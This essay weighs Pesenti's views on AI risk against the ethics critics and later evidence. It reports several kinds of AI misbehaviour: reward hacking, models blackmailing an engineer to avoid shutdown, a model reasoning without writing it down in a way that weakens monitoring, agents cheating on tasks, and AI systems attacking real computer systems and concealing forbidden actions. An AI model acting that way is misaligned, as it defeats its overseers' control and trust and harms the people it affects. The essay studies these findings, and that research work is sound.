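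Amodei and colleagues differed from Pesenti in what they expected next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. The paper suggests that researchers may have studied this problem so little because a system may need to be quite sophisticated to do it dangerously. If so, engineers could fix every fault they can find in today's robot and still have no experience with the faults of a more capable one. The paper also warns that a machine with direct control over the world can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Pesenti hoped that present work would protect people in the far future. Safety researchers agree that some of it will, but they want separate work on problems that appear only as systems become more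 capable.

Some people who start from present harms also take existential risk seriously. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) ranks the risks as Pesenti did, yet accepts that nobody has solved the problem of badly specified goals and that it would be extremely dangerous in a superintelligent system. It argued that there was plenty of time because AI agents were then poor at AI research, an argument that has not held up well. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, places "Doom" on the same spectrum as other harms from AI and would like the two camps to stop fighting each other.

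### The ethics critics' case

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender make the distraction claim more fiercely than Pesenti did. Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, ran in the February 2024 print issue as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They also object that companies build these products by taking artists' work without payment and having badly paid contractors label traumatic material.

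Hanna and Bender blame the companies for the distraction as well as the harm. They argue that corporate laboratories publish unreliable research about what their models can do, that people worried about doom then cite it, and that regulators end up looking at imaginary scenarios. They call the voluntary promises that AI firms made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless" and want policy that draws on independent research.

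They denied that language models could reason at all, which is no longer tenable now that mathematicians have used one, Anthropic's Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their description of takeover as a "fantasy" depends on that denial much more than their list of harms does, since a man whom police arrest because of a bad face match is no better off if the software is clever.

Others focus on who holds power. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little interest in the power of large technology companies. Some of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious, which is a fair criticism of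 them but does not apply to Russell, who rules consciousness out of his argument.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most careful version of the distraction claim in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023. They are AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, and they criticise the ethics camp for dismissing progress in AI. Like that camp, they want regulation, but they don't single out AI companies for blame. They would let research on existential risk continue but object to making that risk a global priority, because attention is limited and governments can pass only so many laws.

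Unlike Pesenti, Richards and colleagues explain how fear of a rogue AI might cause harm. Someone with that fear might support a rule against releasing models openly, but the rule could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. They also expect warning signs, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. In their view, it would have no reason to get rid of people until someone had automated the whole supply chain, which would take a long time and give people many chances to step in. Bengio answers that an AI could pay or manipulate people to act for it. Richards and colleagues would address that danger by fighting today's scams and misinformation, much as Pesenti expected work on present problems to help later.

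Richards and colleagues also use an asteroid analogy, but reach the opposite conclusion from Russell. They write that everyone knows an asteroid could strike Earth, yet governments spend little on preventing it because the chance is low. In Russell's analogy, the asteroid is already on its way. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to prepare for distant dangers than about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 per cent, which is far too high to ignore if it is even roughly right.

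### Where Pesenti differs from the critics

Pesenti ranked the harms in the same order as Hanna and Bender, but he saw them as faults in a product, for the people who build AI to fix. DAIR traces the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and wants regulators to enforce transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. Pesenti also asked for transparency, but companies can offer that on their own terms.

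He was also far more hopeful about the technology than Hanna and Bender, who compare language models to a Magic 8 Ball. He came closest to agreeing with them on GPT-3, which he thought was too biased to use in products.

The critics' best-known accusation doesn't apply to Pesenti. DAIR's Dylan Baker called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", meaning that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerously powerful. Pesenti played down the power of AI, and Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

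## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Pesenti and his critics disagree partly about which harms matter most, and no measurement will settle that. But people can check his claims that human-level AI was far off, that talk of takeover drew attention from present harms, and that work on present problems would help protect people later.

### Pesenti's forecasts

Pesenti was worried about the cost of AI before he quarrelled with Musk. At a conference in July 2019, he cited an OpenAI analysis showing that the computing power behind the best systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. VentureBeat reported that he expected growth to continue but said it could not keep up this pace. He also said that Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford to spend on one experiment. A year later, he told Turck that some training runs cost millions of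 dollars and that this was unsustainable even for Facebook.

He was right about the pace. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But he was wrong about what companies could afford. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The slower pace also matters less than it seems, because fourfold yearly growth still multiplies computing power by about 1,000 in five years, compared with 100,000 for tenfold growth.

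Pesenti was better at predicting which method would succeed than how far it would go. He told Turck that no "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, was coming soon. He also expected self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, to take over almost every area of the field. Large language models, which learn this way, have largely proved him right.

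El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats rising costs as a sign of diminishing returns. He reports that yearly research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores on such a test can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

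El Louadi also argues that people, not models, came up with every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. AI agents have since begun to do some research of their own. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents search the literature, propose ways of training another model to behave better, and test them. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could score every attempt on a public benchmark, and much research has no such check.

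Pesenti's estimate that the field was "1% done", which he gave to Weights & Biases in December 2022, is harder to compare with anything. He had given Turck the same figure in 2020, although he admitted that the progress in between had surprised him. He explained that each advance shows people that intelligence is much wider than they had thought, so the goal moves further away. If the goal recedes as fast as the field advances, the figure never has to change. It is best read as a way of saying that the field had hardly started. Even that is hard to reconcile with a mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with Claude only four years later.

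When Biewald said in 2022 that he could hardly believe how well models wrote code, Pesenti replied that people were overstating it. He called Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, "a very smart auto-complete". He argued that code that is 99 per cent accurate still contains a bug, and that finding the bug can be harder than writing the program from scratch. He expected such tools to make developers faster, but said there was "no way" they would put them out of a job. Within a year he was recruiting only developers who knew how to use tools like GPT and Copilot, according to *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech* (Fore and Suarez, 2023).

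The agents that Chen and colleagues built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 planned and ran whole experiments. Auto-complete only finishes what a programmer has begun, so the term no longer describes the best of these tools. Pesenti's concern about hidden bugs is still valid, because a method can score well on a benchmark even if the code behind it is faulty. The experiments also don't show that developers will lose their jobs.

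Pesenti told Turck in 2020 that machines would not match people within a decade, a forecast that runs to 2030. In August 2023 Bengio estimated 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, so Pesenti could still be right under that estimate. Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, which is much harder to reconcile with Pesenti's forecast.

None of this affects Pesenti's objection to the word "AGI". Even if a machine outdid every expert, he could still deny that its intelligence was general, and no benchmark can settle a dispute about a word. Forecasters can avoid the word by naming the tasks they expect AI to do as well as people.

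### The distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The participants were Americans in the first and third experiments, and half Americans and half Britons in the second. The researchers assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in topic.

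Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the third experiment, which measured everything together, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

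One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but the experiments did not find a large effect on public concern.

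The experiments also tested a weaker form of distraction than the one Pesenti complained about. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also give both kinds of risk a high score, since rating one highly did not require rating the other lower. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

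Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear a takeover also have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

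#### Laws and money

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction claim into four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has on institutions: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

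Swoboda and colleagues' best example is California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which they excuse by arguing that international meetings naturally take up global dangers. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check their examples.

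Those examples stop in 2024. In 2025, California and New York adopted laws on severe risks from the most powerful models. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counts such measures as signs that political attention has shifted away from harms to the public. But a law about catastrophe does not show this by itself. Stronger evidence would be a bill on present harms that failed because legislators were busy with catastrophe, and neither Silva nor Swoboda and colleagues identify one.

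The evidence on funding is thinner. El Louadi asserts that fear of superintelligence diverts money, but he doesn't measure the effect. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations continued to receive grants. In August 2023, for example, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was more than any of its earlier grants to the group. Nobody knows how much such organisations would have received without the statement.

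#### Research

The most useful figures on research effort come from Silva and cover 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers, meaning those on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. In 2025 they overtook ethics papers, which cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

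Silva sees this as a shift away from present harms, but ethics also grew in the same figures. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of the total rose from just under 5 per cent to 6. Safety gained its share mostly from topics other than ethics. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not grown, but there is no way to tell from a count of papers.

The figures fit especially poorly with what Pesenti said in 2020. That year these conferences accepted 34 safety papers and about nine times as many on ethics, so Musk had not distracted the researchers, though he may have been distracting the public.

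Few of the later safety papers are about takeover, either. Most deal with how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave well. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about controlling models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

Silva's case is stronger on what safety research leaves out. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. None of the safety papers names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that some of this follows from the definitions, which usually class social bias in language models as ethics. The omission matters more in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out when a dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for racial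 discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company whose framework lacks this trigger can comply fully and still release a model that treats Black users worse. This shows that existential risk gets a kind of attention that discrimination does not, but it doesn't show that discrimination once had that attention and lost it.

Safety and ethics researchers also write papers mostly with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. This counts against Pesenti's hope that work on present problems will help with later ones, because the people who would have to pass on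 the lessons rarely work together. It does not show that safety took anything from ethics.

### Whether present work carries over

The most interesting part of Pesenti's position was his claim that fixing today's systems would help protect people in the far future, but he never defended it. A 2025 Anthropic experiment bears on that claim. Researchers gave AI models fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own, sometimes did so.

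Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations with a user. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the model to act as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task. Anthropic had trained its models safely for their use at the time, but within a generation or so that training no longer covered what the models were doing.

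The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A third set of examples, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. The model never practised the test situation, yet it improved as much as it did with 28 times as much training on close imitations of the test. It also behaved better in a broader assessment. Combining documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why) with stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

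Training a model on the test itself can do harm if it hides a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model then almost never used blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Pesenti also proposed training against known faults to address bias. Kutasov and colleagues did not study bias, but their results suggest that known faults are a poor guide to new ones.

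Chen and colleagues' results are more favorable to Pesenti. Their agents found repairs for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But benchmarks could already measure all ten faults, and safety researchers worry most about faults that people will not know how to measure.

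By the end of the year Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Anthropic found that one of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This method may therefore stop working as models improve, which is the opposite of what Pesenti hoped for.

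The evidence shows how models behave when they have a chance to do wrong, but not whether making a system fairer will help anyone control a more powerful one. Work on one present harm can also make another worse. Silva cites studies in which alignment training and filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English.

The kinds of failure safety researchers warned about have become present problems. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in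 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

Someone who followed Pesenti's advice today and worked only on making existing systems reliable would have to deal with agents that cheat on tests and hide what they have done. Concealment wasn't a concern in his 2020 example of an unreliable machine, a car that runs off the road. Cheating on a test is still far from taking over the world.
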